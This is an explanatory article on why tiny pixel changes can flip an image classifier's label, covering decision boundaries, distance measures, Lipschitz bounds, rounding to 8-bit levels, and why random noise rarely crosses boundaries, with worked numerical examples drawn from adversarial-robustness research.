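# Why small pixel changes can flip an image classifier's answer: decision boundaries, input noise and local robustness guarantees

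## What is a decision boundary, and what counts as a small change to an image?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "panda" or "school bus". Since 2012 the leading classifiers have been neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic. Training adjusts the constants in that arithmetic, called weights, on a large collection of labelled pictures until the network labels most of them correctly. For nearly any picture that a network trained this way classifies correctly, someone with access to the network can compute a second picture that looks the same to a person but gets a different label. Researchers call the second picture an adversarial example.

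Most of the terms used to discuss adversarial examples come from geometry. They describe an image as a point and a change to the image as a step with a length and a direction.

### Images as points on a grid

A digital colour image holds three values for each pixel, one for each of its red, green and blue channels. In the usual format, each value is stored in eight bits, so it is a whole number from 0 to 255. CIFAR-10 is a standard research collection of 60,000 small pictures in ten classes, such as airplane, cat and truck. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* describes each 32×32 picture as 3,072 bytes: 1,024 red values, then 1,024 green, then 1,024 blue. Classifiers for larger photographs commonly take 224×224 pixels, or 150,528 values.

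Just as two numbers fix a point on a map, 3,072 numbers fix a point in a space with 3,072 dimensions. Researchers usually divide the values by 255, so that each coordinate runs from 0 to 1. The pictures an 8-bit file can hold then form a grid with a spacing of 1/255, about 0.004. Moving a channel by one grid step is a one-level change, the smallest the format allows, and people cannot see it even when every channel moves together. If each of the 3,072 channels can go down one level, stay the same or go up one, the number of possible pictures has 1,466 digits.

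The grid of pixel values comes from the file format. A network can compute just as well with values between the grid points, and some well-known adversarial examples contain such values.

### Scores, margins and boundaries

A network computes one number for each class from the list of pixel values. This number is called the score, or the logit in many papers. The classifier answers with the class whose score is highest. Most networks then convert the scores into probabilities with a formula called softmax, which keeps them in the same order and so never changes the answer.

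The simplest classifiers are linear, meaning each score is a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant. Stanford CS231n (2025), a university course on computer vision, gives an example with four pixel values: 56, 231, 24 and 2. The weights for "cat" are 0.2, −0.5, 0.1 and 2.0 and the constant is 1.1, so the cat score is −96.8. The dog score is 437.9 and the ship score is 60.75. (The slide shows 61.95 for the ship because it leaves out the constant of −1.2.) The classifier therefore answers "dog", and its margin, the highest score minus the runner-up's, is about 377. A deep network has many layers of arithmetic instead of one, but its last step is also to pick the class with the highest score.

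An even smaller example can go on paper. Suppose an image has only two pixels, with brightness x and y between 0 and 1, and the classifier has two classes:

- cat score = 3x + y
- dog score = x + 2y + 0.5

For the image with x = 0.6 and y = 0.6, the cat score is 2.4 and the dog score is 2.3, so the classifier answers "cat" with a margin of 0.1. Subtracting the dog formula from the cat formula gives the cat score's lead, 2x − y − 0.5. The lead is zero along the line y = 2x − 0.5, which crosses the square of possible images from x = 0.25 on the bottom edge to x = 0.75 on the top edge. The classifier labels every image to the right of the line "cat" and every image to the left "dog". These two areas are the class regions, and the line between them is the decision boundary.

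In real networks too, a class region is the set of all inputs that get the same answer, and the decision boundary is the set of inputs where two classes tie for the highest score. Ties between lower-scoring classes don't affect the answer. The margin shrinks to zero as an image approaches the boundary.

An image classifier's decision boundary can't be drawn in full. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, a review of the field by Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020), points out that for most networks in practical use, no one can write down a formula for the class regions. Researchers instead look at flat slices. They pick an image and two directions, then colour each point of the resulting plane by the class the network assigns it. Slices through the same image can look very different. One pair of directions may show a sharply curved boundary close by, another may show a nearly straight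 one, and a pair picked at random usually shows no boundary nearby.

### Measuring a change

To call a change small, one needs a ruler, and the literature uses mainly three. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, set them out side by side:

- The L0 size of a change is the number of values that differ.
- The L2 size is the ordinary straight-line distance between the two images: square every difference, add the squares, take the root.
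- The L-infinity size is the largest change to any single value, however many others changed too.

Papers differ in how they count L0 size. Carlini and Wagner count pixels, so altering the red, green and blue values of one pixel gives an L0 size of 1, while other work counts channels and gets 3.

If every channel value changes by one level, each difference is 1/255, so the L2 size of the change across n values is √n/255. This is √3,072/255, or about 0.22, for a 32×32 image, and √150,528/255, or about 1.52, for a 224×224 image.

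| Change | L0 (values) | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One channel by one level | 1 | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| Every channel by one level, 32×32 | 3,072 | 0.22 | 0.004 |
| Every channel by one level, 224×224 | 150,528 | 1.52 | 0.004 |
| One channel from 0 to 255 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the last two rows, changing a single channel from zero to full strength can leave a visible speck and has an L2 size of 1. Changing every channel of a 224×224 photograph by one level is invisible, but has an L2 size of about 1.5. Tiny changes to many values add up to a large L2 size, and the total grows with the number of values in the image.

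None of the three distance measures captures how different two images look to people, and Carlini and Wagner don't claim that one of them is best. A photograph shifted sideways by one pixel looks the same, yet the values along every sharp edge may change by dozens of levels. The mismatch matters less for very small changes, because if no channel changes by more than a level or two, the picture looks unchanged whatever the pattern. This is one reason the L-infinity measure is popular. Researchers still state their limits in levels. *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard from which *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) took 17 of its classifiers, ranks networks for large photographs by their accuracy when every channel may change by up to four levels.

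### Chosen changes and random ones

There are too many possible changes to try one by one, so the usual way to find a harmful one is to follow a gradient. A gradient is a list of rates, one per input value, each giving how fast some output rises or falls as that value increases. In the two-pixel example, the gradient of the cat's lead is (2, −1): raising x by a small amount widens the lead by twice that amount, and raising y by a small amount narrows it by that amount. Lowering x and raising y by one level each therefore reduces the lead by 3/255. The lead starts at 0.1, so it is still positive after eight levels but negative after nine, when the answer becomes "dog". In a real network the rates vary with the input, but backpropagation, which is also used in training, computes all 3,072 or 150,528 of them in one pass. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial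 Examples*, took a single step of this kind. They used the sign of each rate for the training loss, a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse, to move every input value by the same small amount in the direction that raised the loss. Other searches take many smaller steps and recompute the gradient after each one.

A change found by such a search is called a worst-case perturbation, although the search may have missed a worse one. A failed search therefore doesn't prove that no change can flip the answer. Ruling out every change up to some size requires a certificate, which is a computed proof that the answer stays the same.

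Random noise is a different kind of change, drawn from a probability distribution without reference to the network or the image. Suppose a separate coin toss for each of the two pixels decides whether it goes up or down by nine levels. Of the four possible outcomes, only x down and y up turns the cat into a dog. All four have the same L0, L2 and L-infinity size, so size alone does not determine what a change will do. Inputs to real networks can vary in thousands of directions instead of two, and Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues report that noise has to be very strong before it alters the answer of such a network.

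### The discovery

Christian Szegedy, then a researcher at Google, came across the effect in 2011. In Scale AI's interview *Christian Szegedy*, he recalls setting the examples aside for almost two years, until Wojciech Zaremba proposed a joint paper on various oddities of neural networks. Several people dropped their own contributions as not interesting enough, so the paper was mostly about adversarial examples. It appeared in December 2013 as *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, with seven authors. In 2024 the conference that had accepted it, ICLR (2024), made it runner-up for its first Test of Time award. Lecture slides on the subject by Carlini (2018) list it next to another 2013 paper, by Battista Biggio and colleagues, on evading machine-learning systems.

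Szegedy and co-authors tested networks that read handwritten digits. They also tested AlexNet, the network that had made deep learning famous. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* describes AlexNet as a network with eight layers and 60 million weights that takes the 150,528 colour values of a photograph and returns a probability for each of 1,000 classes. In a 2012 contest, a version of AlexNet failed to include the correct label in its five best guesses for 15.3 percent of the test photographs, compared with 26.2 percent for the second-best entry.

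The team took a picture and a wrong label, and searched for the nearest picture, by L2 distance, that the network would classify under that label. Solving this exactly is very hard, so they instead minimised a weighted sum of the squared distance from the original and a penalty for not yet having the wrong label, adjusting the weighting until the distance was as short as they could make it. This worked reliably, and on photographs the altered pictures were so close to the originals that people could not tell them apart.

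This was surprising because the networks did well on photographs they had not been trained on, which many researchers took as a sign that the layers extracted abstract content, such as the presence of a panda, and discarded pixel-level detail. An invisible change should then have had no effect. It was even stranger that a picture altered to fool one network often fooled others, including networks with a different design and networks trained on different pictures. If the errors had been accidents of one training run, separately trained networks would have been unlikely to share them.

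The 2013 paper did not show that a one-level change is enough, and the best-known example does not quite show it either. Goodfellow and colleagues altered a photograph of a panda by 0.007 per value, on the scale their network used for its inputs. They describe this as the size of the smallest bit in an 8-bit image. The network classified the original as a panda with about 60 percent confidence and the altered version as a gibbon with 99 percent. But Goodfellow later explained in *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples* that the change was made to the 32-bit numbers fed into the network and was too small to alter the printed 8-bit picture. The altered image therefore lies between the grid points, and saving it as an ordinary image file would have restored the original.

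Carlini and Wagner rounded their altered images to whole levels before counting a success. When rounding undid the misclassification, they restored it by adjusting one pixel value at a time, which always worked. In what they call an extreme example, they made Inception v3, a network that takes 299×299 photographs, misclassify images by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel. Flipping that bit raises an even value by one level and lowers an odd value by one, so they could choose which values to change but not the direction of each change. Newer designs are still vulnerable. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) introduces the effect as a pair of pictures that look identical to the eye but get different answers.

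The layers of a network like AlexNet mostly multiply, add and keep the larger of two numbers. These operations are all continuous, so the scores are too, and no score can jump as a pixel value moves gradually from 153 to 154. The answer must still change somewhere, because any classifier with more than one answer has a decision boundary, with almost identical images on either side. But changing pixel values by only a step or two is enough to move ordinary photographs that the network classifies correctly across that boundary. In the panda's case, a change too small to be stored in an image file turned the network's answer from a fairly confident "panda" to a nearly certain "gibbon".

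## How can a continuous function change its answer under the smallest possible change?

A continuous function has no jumps. You can keep the change in its output as small as you like by making the change in its input small enough, but continuity puts no limit on how small that has to be. Take a function of one number x that stays at 0 until x reaches 0.500, rises in a straight line to 1 at 0.501, and stays there. It is continuous, but a one-level change in a pixel, 1/255 or about 0.004, is about four times as wide as the rise, so it can move the output all the way from 0 to 1.

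The usual measure of steepness is the Lipschitz constant, an upper limit on how much the output can change per unit of change in the input. Luo (2025), in *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks*, describes it as worst-case sensitivity to small changes. The function above has a Lipschitz constant of 1,000. Some continuous functions, such as the square root, have no Lipschitz constant. The square root rises by 0.01 as its input goes from 0 to 0.0001, a rate of 100, and by 0.001 as its input goes from 0 to 0.000001, a rate of 1,000. The rate grows without limit as the input nears 0. A continuous function therefore may have no limit on its steepness, and only a low limit protects a classifier's answer.

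### Where the jump comes from

The class scores are continuous because the layers only multiply, add and keep the larger of two numbers. The ReLU, for example, leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero, so its graph has a kink at zero but no jump. The scores also have a maximum steepness, because each layer can magnify a difference by at most a fixed factor, and the product of these factors limits how much the whole network can magnify it.

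The jump happens at the last step, when the classifier picks the label with the highest score. If "cat" has 2.401 and "dog" has 2.400, the answer is "cat". Lowering the "cat" score by 0.001 and raising the "dog" score by 0.001 changes the answer to "dog". The answer changes all at once because there is no label halfway between the two.

Continuity guarantees that an image with a positive margin must change by some amount, however small, before the margin reaches zero. Every such image therefore sits in a small ball of inputs that all get the same answer. The ball's size depends on how steeply the scores change.

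### Limits on steepness from multiplying layers

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, showed how to limit how much a whole network can stretch the distance between two inputs, by multiplying the limits for its layers. If one layer can stretch a distance at most threefold and the next at most fourfold, the two together can stretch it at most twelvefold. For a layer of weighted sums, this limit is the largest singular value of its table of weights. ReLUs and max-pooling, the step that keeps the largest of several numbers, never stretch a distance.

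The limits were 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5 and 11 for AlexNet's five convolutional layers, and 3.12, 4 and 4 for its last three layers. Their product is about 790,000, not counting AlexNet's normalisation layers.

That limit is far too high to be useful. Suppose the network's inputs run from 0 to 1 and an image has a comfortable margin of 10. The gap between two scores can change at most √2 times as fast as the whole list of scores, so the limit guarantees the answer out to an L2 distance of about 0.000009. Changing one channel of one pixel by one level moves the image an L2 distance of about 0.004, so the guarantee doesn't cover even the smallest possible change to a pixel.

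The product is loose because it equals the true constant only if the direction each layer stretches most is also the direction the next layer stretches most. For example, suppose the first layer doubles x and halves y, and the second halves x and doubles y. Each can stretch a distance twofold, so the product is 4, but together they return the input unchanged, so the true constant is 1. A deep network can have some of this mismatch at every layer. ReLUs also switch off part of the signal, and the limit has to cover every possible input, including ones that look nothing like photographs. Szegedy and colleagues noted that a small enough limit would rule out adversarial examples, but a large one doesn't prove that they exist.

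The panda that became a gibbon illustrates how little steepness is needed. Softmax makes the ratio of two classes' probabilities depend only on the difference between their scores. When "panda" was at about 60 percent, "gibbon" was at most 40, so the panda score was higher by at least 0.4. When "gibbon" was at 99 percent, its score was higher by at least 4.6. The difference between the scores therefore changed by at least 5. The image changed by 0.007 in each of 150,528 values, which has an L2 size of 2.7, so the average slope was at least 1.8. Even if the difference changed by ten times that minimum, the average slope would be under 20.

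### Claims that networks are discontinuous

A trained network's scores are continuous, although some papers describe trained networks as having jumps. Szegedy and colleagues wrote in their abstract that the mappings are "fairly discontinuous to a significant extent", and Peck, Roels and colleagues (2017) called them "significantly discontinuous". But Szegedy and colleagues also gave finite limits for AlexNet's layers, which would be impossible for a function with jumps. Peck and colleagues derived lower bounds on the change needed to alter a network's answer, and continuity ensures that such a bound can be above zero. Both descriptions make sense if "discontinuous" means "very steep".

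Every correctly classified image with a positive margin has a ball around it that contains no adversarial examples. Adversarial examples therefore can't be dense in the way the rational numbers are, since the rationals come arbitrarily close to every point on the number line. Szegedy and colleagues made that comparison in one of the earliest explanations of adversarial examples. They suggested that these inputs are extremely rare but dense, "much like the rational numbers", so that some lie near virtually every test image. Misclassified inputs also fill solid volumes rather than being isolated points, because a wrong class with a clear lead at one input also leads at every input close enough to it. These volumes may be very thin.

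A function that takes an image and returns a label jumps at every decision boundary by definition, even for the simplest linear classifier. Shu, Xi and Kamhoua (2022) define a network's function this way in *Understanding Adversarial Examples Through Deep Neural Network's Classification Boundary and Uncertainty Regions*. After sampling misclassified regions around individual images, they conjectured that this function is discontinuous at the edges of these regions and perhaps inside some of them. The conjecture is false if applied to the scores of the networks they trained, which are continuous because every layer is continuous.

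A network can be Lipschitz continuous and still have adversarial examples around every image, since a Lipschitz constant of 790,000 leaves room for them. Shu and colleagues questioned Lipschitz continuity because proofs that limit a trained network's error on new data assume it. They reasoned that if adversarial examples surround every image, the assumption might fail. Those proofs also limit only the average error on freshly drawn images, so they don't cover images chosen by an attacker.

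Some classifiers do have jumps in their scores by design. In *Discretization based Solutions for Secure Machine Learning against Adversarial Attacks*, Panda, Chakraborty and Roy (2019) rounded every pixel value to one of four levels before the network received it, so 63 enters as 32 and 64 enters as 96. On CIFAR-10 this lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures from 88.9 to 82 percent, but it helped the network withstand a one-step gradient attack. With ordinary 8-bit input, the network already lost accuracy when the attack could change each channel by 1. With four levels, its accuracy was still about 79 percent when the attack could change each channel by 8 or 16.

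This is weak evidence of real robustness, since one-step attacks are among the easiest to resist. Rounding wipes out most small changes, but it magnifies those that cross a threshold. If pixel values are spread evenly, more than a third lie within 16 levels of a threshold, and an attacker who targets those pixels can move each one by 64 levels after rounding. The experiment does show that having jumps and being vulnerable to small changes are separate properties.

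### A flip that every classifier must have

For some images, the smallest possible change, one level in one channel, must change the classifier's answer. Suppose a classifier correctly labels a cat picture and a dog picture from CIFAR-10. We can turn the cat picture into the dog picture by changing one channel value at a time, one level per step. This takes at most 783,360 steps, because each picture has 3,072 channel values and each value moves at most 255 levels. The label starts as "cat" and ends as "dog", so at some step a change of one level in one channel must make the label stop being "cat".

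This argument applies to any classifier, even a perfect one, and doesn't require a neural network or a continuous function. It also applies to a person who must give every picture one of ten labels and never changes their mind. The only way to avoid such a flip is to give every picture the same label. Changing the channels in a different order gives a different walk with its own flip, so flips occur in a great many places.

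We would expect a good classifier to change its answer somewhere in the middle of the walk, where the picture is a jumble of cat and dog and no label is right. Because the scores are continuous, a single step barely changes them, so the top two scores must be nearly tied on both sides of the flip. One step can't turn a confident "panda" into a confident "gibbon". Adversarial examples are surprising because they show that the boundary runs only a level or two per channel away from ordinary, clear photographs.

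This looks like a fault because, as Goodfellow and colleagues argued, it isn't rational for a classifier to respond to a change if every part of it is too small for an 8-bit image to store. The walk shows that no useful classifier can meet a standard like this everywhere, since a classifier that ignored every one-level change at every image would give all images the same label. But Goodfellow and colleagues applied the standard only to problems with well-separated classes, and natural photographs of cats and dogs are far apart in pixel values. A classifier could in principle change its answer only in the empty space between them.

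### How small shifts add up

Goodfellow and colleagues also gave the best-known explanation of why the boundary comes so close, using only a weighted sum. Suppose a score is the sum of n pixel values, each multiplied by a weight, and an attacker may change each value by at most ε. The attacker raises the score most by adding ε to every value with a positive weight and subtracting ε from every value with a negative one. Together these changes raise the score by ε × m × n, where m is the average absolute value of the weights. The L-infinity size of the change stays at ε however many pixels there are, but the increase in the score grows with their number.

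For a 224×224 photograph, n is 150,528. Suppose every weight has size 0.01, some positive and some negative, and the attacker moves every channel by one level, choosing each direction so that the shifts in the score add up. Each channel shifts the score by 0.01/255, or about 0.00004, and all of them together shift it by about 5.9. If the directions are random instead, most of the shifts cancel, and the typical total is √n times a single shift, or about 0.015.

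| Change | Shift in score, 32×32 image | Shift in score, 224×224 image |
|---|---|---|
| One channel by one level | 0.00004 | 0.00004 |
| Every channel by one level, random directions | 0.002 | 0.015 |
| Every channel by one level, worst directions | 0.12 | 5.9 |

A shift of 5.9 is large. In a ten-class network that Carlini and Wagner measured, the sizes of all ten scores added up to only 5.8 on average. A class with a probability of 95 percent against a single rival has a score about 2.9 higher than the rival's. Lowering that score by 5.9 reduces the class's probability to about 5 percent.

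The example also shows that the score's steepness depends on how the size of a change is measured. Changing a single channel by one unit moves the score by only 0.01. A change of L2 size 1 can move it by 3.9, and a change of L-infinity size 1 can move it by 1,505. Someone who tests the channels one at a time would therefore miss how much the score can move when many channels change together.

The same gap appears in real networks. *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* (2023) tested two standard photograph classifiers with random changes drawn from a ball with a radius ten times the L2 size of the successful attack. It tried 2,000 of these changes on each image, and at least one flipped the answer for no more than 2.5 percent of the images.

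Experiments on linear classifiers directly support the argument. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, with an error rate of 1.6 percent. When they moved every pixel by 0.25 in the worst direction, the error rate rose to 99 percent. That change is 64 brightness levels, far more than is needed to fool a classifier on a photograph, but these images have only 784 pixels and are almost purely black and white. Szegedy and colleagues, also using handwritten digits, needed an average change per pixel of 0.062 to bring a linear classifier to zero accuracy. They needed 0.058 and 0.065 for two networks with hidden layers, so depth made hardly any difference.

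Applying the argument to deep networks also requires assuming that a network behaves almost like a weighted sum over the short distance to an adversarial example. A network with ReLUs is exactly linear only within separate regions of its input space, called linear pieces. Within each piece, the same ReLUs stay switched on and a single weighted sum gives each score. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that an image and its adversarial version were in different linear pieces, and that the path between them crossed more pieces than a path in a random direction. The paper concludes that this falsifies the basic assumption of the linear explanation.

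The strict version of the linear argument is false because the weights change from one linear piece of the network to the next. But the sum of many small pixel changes still grows as long as most of the weights keep their sign. Carlini and Wagner found that the score of the target class rose almost in a straight line on the way from 1,000 test images to their adversarial versions, with a correlation above 0.9. This can happen even if the path has many small kinks. The argument has a bigger gap because it takes the size of the weights as given. If the average weight shrank in proportion as the number of pixels grew, the total shift would not grow at all, and the argument doesn't explain why training leaves the weights as large as it does.

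### What one level does to trained networks

Carlini and Wagner attacked Inception v3 on 1,000 photographs that it classified correctly, and every attack succeeded. They needed an average L-infinity change of 0.004 (one level) to get any wrong answer, 0.006 (one and a half levels) to get a randomly chosen wrong label, and 0.01 (two and a half levels) to get the least likely label. Since a randomly chosen label took more than one level on average, their claim that lowest-bit changes are enough to produce "any desired label" seems to hold only for some photographs and labels.

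The figure is similar for small pictures. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) searched for the nearest misclassified input to each picture. For an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network, the average L-infinity distance was 0.006, again about one and a half levels. For a network trained on adversarial examples, it was 0.024, or six levels. The boundary may be closer than these distances, but not farther, because the distance any attack finds is an upper bound on the true minimum (*Adversarial Frontiers*, 2026).

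Other studies fix the size of the change and count how many images the classifier still gets right. Many use AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks that needs no tuning by hand. In *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* (2021), AutoAttack changed each value by at most 0.001, about a quarter of one level. This cut the accuracy of ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, from 76.9 to 17.8 percent, and that of DeiT-S, which uses the newer transformer design, from 76.8 to 22.1 percent. When changes of up to four levels were allowed, the accuracy of both networks fell to zero.

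If the attacker may use values between the grid points, accuracy against one-level attacks can be no higher than 17.8 and 22.1 percent, because any change within a quarter of a level is also within one level. The model's design matters at this scale. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* (2021) measured 39.8 percent accuracy for the transformer ViT-B/16 at a radius of 0.001. ConvNeXt-S, a more recent convolutional network, classified 82.7 percent of unaltered images correctly, but its accuracy fell to 15.9 percent at the smallest radius tested and to zero at the next.

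Training makes a much larger difference than design. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, from November 2026, lists two networks trained to resist attacks, both with the Swin-B design and 87.8 million weights. At four levels, where ResNet-50 and DeiT-S got nothing right, one was right 38.8 percent of the time and the other 53.1 percent. Their accuracy on unaltered photographs was 75.3 and 79.1 percent, so even the better one lost about a third of its correct answers to changes that people can't see.

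Researchers now run the same tests on vision-language models, which learn from pictures paired with text. The best known is CLIP, which classifies an image by finding the class description that fits it best. These models are often tested with changes of one level, which cause many errors even in versions with extra training against attacks. *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models* (2026) reports results for FARE, which retrains CLIP to resist attacks. FARE's average accuracy was 52.75 percent on unaltered images and 30.64 percent when AutoAttack could change each channel by one level. A version trained and tested at two levels scored 42.81 percent on unaltered images and 16.35 percent under attack, so training for the larger change also lowered accuracy on unaltered images.

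In *What Makes VLMs Robust?* (2026), a newer method, R-Adapt+, beat FARE by 6.8 points under one gradient attack and 8.5 under another, with changes of up to one level. When the task was picking the right caption for a photograph rather than classification, its first choice was right 79.7 percent of the time with changes of up to two levels, compared with 77.8 percent for FARE.

### Rounding to whole levels

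Many of these attacks produce pixel values that fall between whole levels, and these fractions are lost when the image is saved. Carlini and Wagner thought that rounding would only slightly weaken an adversarial example, and they repaired any image that stopped working after rounding. To check how often rounding matters, Bu, Duan and colleagues (2019), in *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem*, ran 20 publicly available tools with their default settings, rounded the results to whole levels and tested them again. For 14 of the tools, some images that had fooled the classifier no longer did.

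The losses varied widely between attacks. The success rate of Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack fell from 100 to 10 percent on Inception v3. DeepFool, which also looks for very small changes, fell from 100 to 23 percent on a different network. The basic iterative method, which repeats the sign step described earlier, stayed at 100 percent.

Rounding pixel values to whole levels can undo an attack because the changes are so small. An Inception v3 image has 268,203 values. Carlini and Wagner's attack changed images by an average L2 distance of 0.96 when the target label was chosen at random. If a change of that length is spread evenly, each value moves by a little less than half a level, and rounding restores the original image. Attacks that look for the shortest change also stop as soon as they cross the boundary, so a small disturbance can push the image back. The basic iterative method moves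 in whole levels, so rounding leaves its images unchanged. Bu and colleagues confirmed the effect of stopping at the boundary by giving this method a final search for the exact point where the answer flips. Rounding then undid 90 percent of its successes.

So an attack that ignores the grid can seem to succeed but fail once the picture is saved. Stored images are still vulnerable, though. In a test on handwritten digits, Bu and colleagues switched on Carlini and Wagner's repair step and recovered much of the lost success without making the changes larger. The linear argument suggests why the grid offers little protection. The worst change within a limit of one level moves every channel up or down by exactly one level, so it already fits the grid.

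An attack can also take the grid into account from the start. In *Walking on the Edge*, Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues (2019) attacked Inception v3 on 1,000 photographs and compared ways of rounding. When they rounded only at the end, the average L2 distance was 1.43. It fell to 0.28 when they rounded after every step, so that later steps could correct the rounding error, and adjusted the step lengths to allow for rounding. The attack succeeded on every photograph that the network had classified correctly, and all the results were valid 8-bit images. Changing about 5,100 of an image's 268,203 values by one level each, or about 2 percent of them, gives a distance of 0.28.

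### Changing only a few pixels

An attacker can also change a few pixels by a large amount. In the worked example, moving one channel across its whole range shifts the score by 0.01, so a shift of 5.9 would take 590 channels, or about 200 pixels. Real networks depend more on some pixels than on others, so an attacker who searches for the most influential ones can change fewer. On average, Carlini and Wagner needed to change 48 of 89,401 pixels to get any wrong label from Inception v3, 410 to get a randomly chosen label, and 5,200 to get the least likely label.

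On CIFAR-10, where a picture has 1,024 pixels, getting the network to give the easiest wrong label took changes to 5.9 pixels on average. That average includes zeros for the roughly 20 percent of pictures that the network already misclassified, so the average for the rest is about seven. The hardest wrong label took 24. Bu and colleagues also list an attack by Su and colleagues that alters only one pixel, which it finds by trying many candidates and recombining the best. People can often see changes of this kind.

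Changing one channel by one level has 1/255 of the effect of changing it across its whole range. In the worked example, such a change can flip the answer only if the top two scores are already within 0.00004 of each other. An ordinary photograph is almost never that close to a tie, but an attack can bring it there. When Carlini and Wagner's repair step restores a wrong label, its last adjustment flips the network's answer by changing a single pixel value.

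## Why does random noise so rarely do what a chosen change does?

An attacker can flip the label of most photographs by changing each channel by a level or two, yet random noise many times stronger usually doesn't change it. This is because a larger share of the attacker's change is in the direction of the decision boundary.

### Noise near a flat boundary

Suppose the boundary near an image is a plane at L2 distance r. An attacker who knows where the plane is can move the image straight towards it and reach it after a distance r. Moving the image parallel to the plane, however far, brings it no closer.

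Gaussian noise adds an independent random value, with mean zero and standard deviation σ, to each of the d channels. The squares of these values average σ², so the noise has a length of about σ√d. If the direction of the shortest route to the plane is written as d numbers whose squares add up to 1, the noise moves the image towards the plane by the sum of each noise value times the matching number. A sum of independent Gaussian values is itself Gaussian, and the variance of this one is σ² times the sum of those squares, which is σ². The movement towards the plane therefore has standard deviation σ, however many channels the image has. The noise carries the image across the plane when this movement exceeds r, which happens with probability Φ(−r/σ), where Φ(t) is the chance that a standard Gaussian value falls below t.

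A 224×224 RGB photograph has d = 150,528 pixel values, so √d is about 388. Suppose the boundary is a flat plane at distance r = 0.5 and the noise has standard deviation σ = 0.1 in each value, which is about 25 levels per channel and plainly visible as grain. The noise vector is then about σ√d = 38.8 long, or 78 times r. But it crosses the plane only if its component in that direction exceeds r, which is five standard deviations. This happens about three times in ten million. Even if all 999 rival classes had flat boundaries at this distance, the noise would cross one of them less than three times in ten thousand.

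| Noise per channel (σ) | Length of noise | Length divided by r | Chance of crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 (one level) | 1.5 | 3 | practically zero |
| 0.1 | 38.8 | 78 | 3 in 10 million |
| 0.2 | 77.6 | 155 | 0.6% |
| 0.5 | 194 | 388 | 16% |

In the first row, the noise is three times as long as the distance to the plane, but the chance that it crosses the plane is a decimal point followed by more than 3,500 zeros. If the shortest route uses every channel equally, an attacker can reach the plane by moving each channel a third of one level.

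### The √d gap

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, compared how far an image must move before its label changes, either along the shortest path or forwards or backwards along a random direction. A step of length 1 in a random direction typically brings the image only about 1/√d closer to a flat boundary, so the image must move about √d times as far as it would along the shortest path. This is the same factor of about 388 as between the worst directions and random ones in the earlier weighted-sum example.

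Fawzi and colleagues also studied an intermediate case, semi-random noise, in which the attacker can use only combinations of m random directions in the d-dimensional input space. These directions capture about m/d of the squared length of the shortest route to the boundary, so the attacker needs a change about √(d/m) times the minimum. If m is 1 percent of d, the change is only about ten times the minimum. For a 224×224 photograph, 1 percent is about 1,500 directions, and the change needed is almost 40 times smaller than with random noise alone.

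In one demonstration, random noise made VGG-F, a network for large photographs, label a cauliflower as an artichoke, but the noise was clearly visible. When the attacker could combine ten random directions, a much fainter change was enough. Another demonstration allowed only combinations of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" at various sizes and positions. The words were invisible in the finished picture, but the network called it a pineapple. The word patterns were not random directions, so the √(d/m) rule doesn't strictly cover them.

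### How flat the boundary has to be

Real boundaries curve, and curvature matters more for noise than for an attack because noise moves the image much farther. A surface with radius of curvature R bends away from a flat plane by about L²/2R over a sideways distance L. For a random step of length r√d, the bend is about r²d/2R, which equals r when R = rd/2. With r = 0.5 and d = 150,528, that radius is about 38,000. The space of 224×224 images is only 388 across from its black corner to its white one, so the boundary would have to be almost perfectly flat across the whole space for the bend to stay smaller than r.

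Fawzi and colleagues proved that the √(d/m) rule also holds, up to constant factors, for curved boundaries that are flat enough. They measured curvature at each point on the boundary by the largest ball that touches the boundary there and stays on one side of it. Their proof requires the smallest such ball anywhere on the boundary to have a radius of at least about 5rd/m. This requirement applies separately to each pair of competing classes, since the overall boundary can have sharp corners where three classes meet.

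They tested the rule on four networks, using 1,000 images for each and values of m from d/4 down to d/100. On average, the measured distance was between 1.00 and 1.10 times the predicted one. For the two networks that classify large photographs, the difference was never more than 4 percent.

This is good evidence for semi-random noise, but the comparison stops at m = d/100 and doesn't include a single random direction, where the flatness condition is hardest to meet. Fawzi and colleagues estimated from two-dimensional slices of the boundary that real networks meet the condition when m is about d/1000, which is still about 150 directions for a large photograph. A slice can miss curvature in other directions, and boundaries may bend sharply along a few directions that many images share.

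### Reading the distance from errors in noise

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, tested fully random noise by using the flat-boundary rule in reverse, calculating the distance to the boundary from the share of noisy copies that get the wrong label. A Gaussian value goes more than 2.33 standard deviations in one direction 1 percent of the time, so an error rate of 1 percent at σ = 0.1 puts the boundary 0.23 away. On a CIFAR-10 picture, this noise is about 5.54 long, so the error rate implies an adversarial example 24 times closer than a typical noisy copy. In three dimensions, the same noise would be only about 0.17 long, shorter than the distance to the boundary.

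For each test picture, Ford and colleagues found the noise level that produced a 1 percent error rate, then used a gradient attack to look for the nearest error. For most pictures from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the distance to that error was close to what the flat-boundary rule predicts. The network trained on adversarial examples deviated most from this prediction, as its boundary was farther away than its errors in noise suggested. They concluded that adversarial examples are about as close as one should expect from a network's errors in noise, so a strangely shaped boundary isn't needed to explain them.

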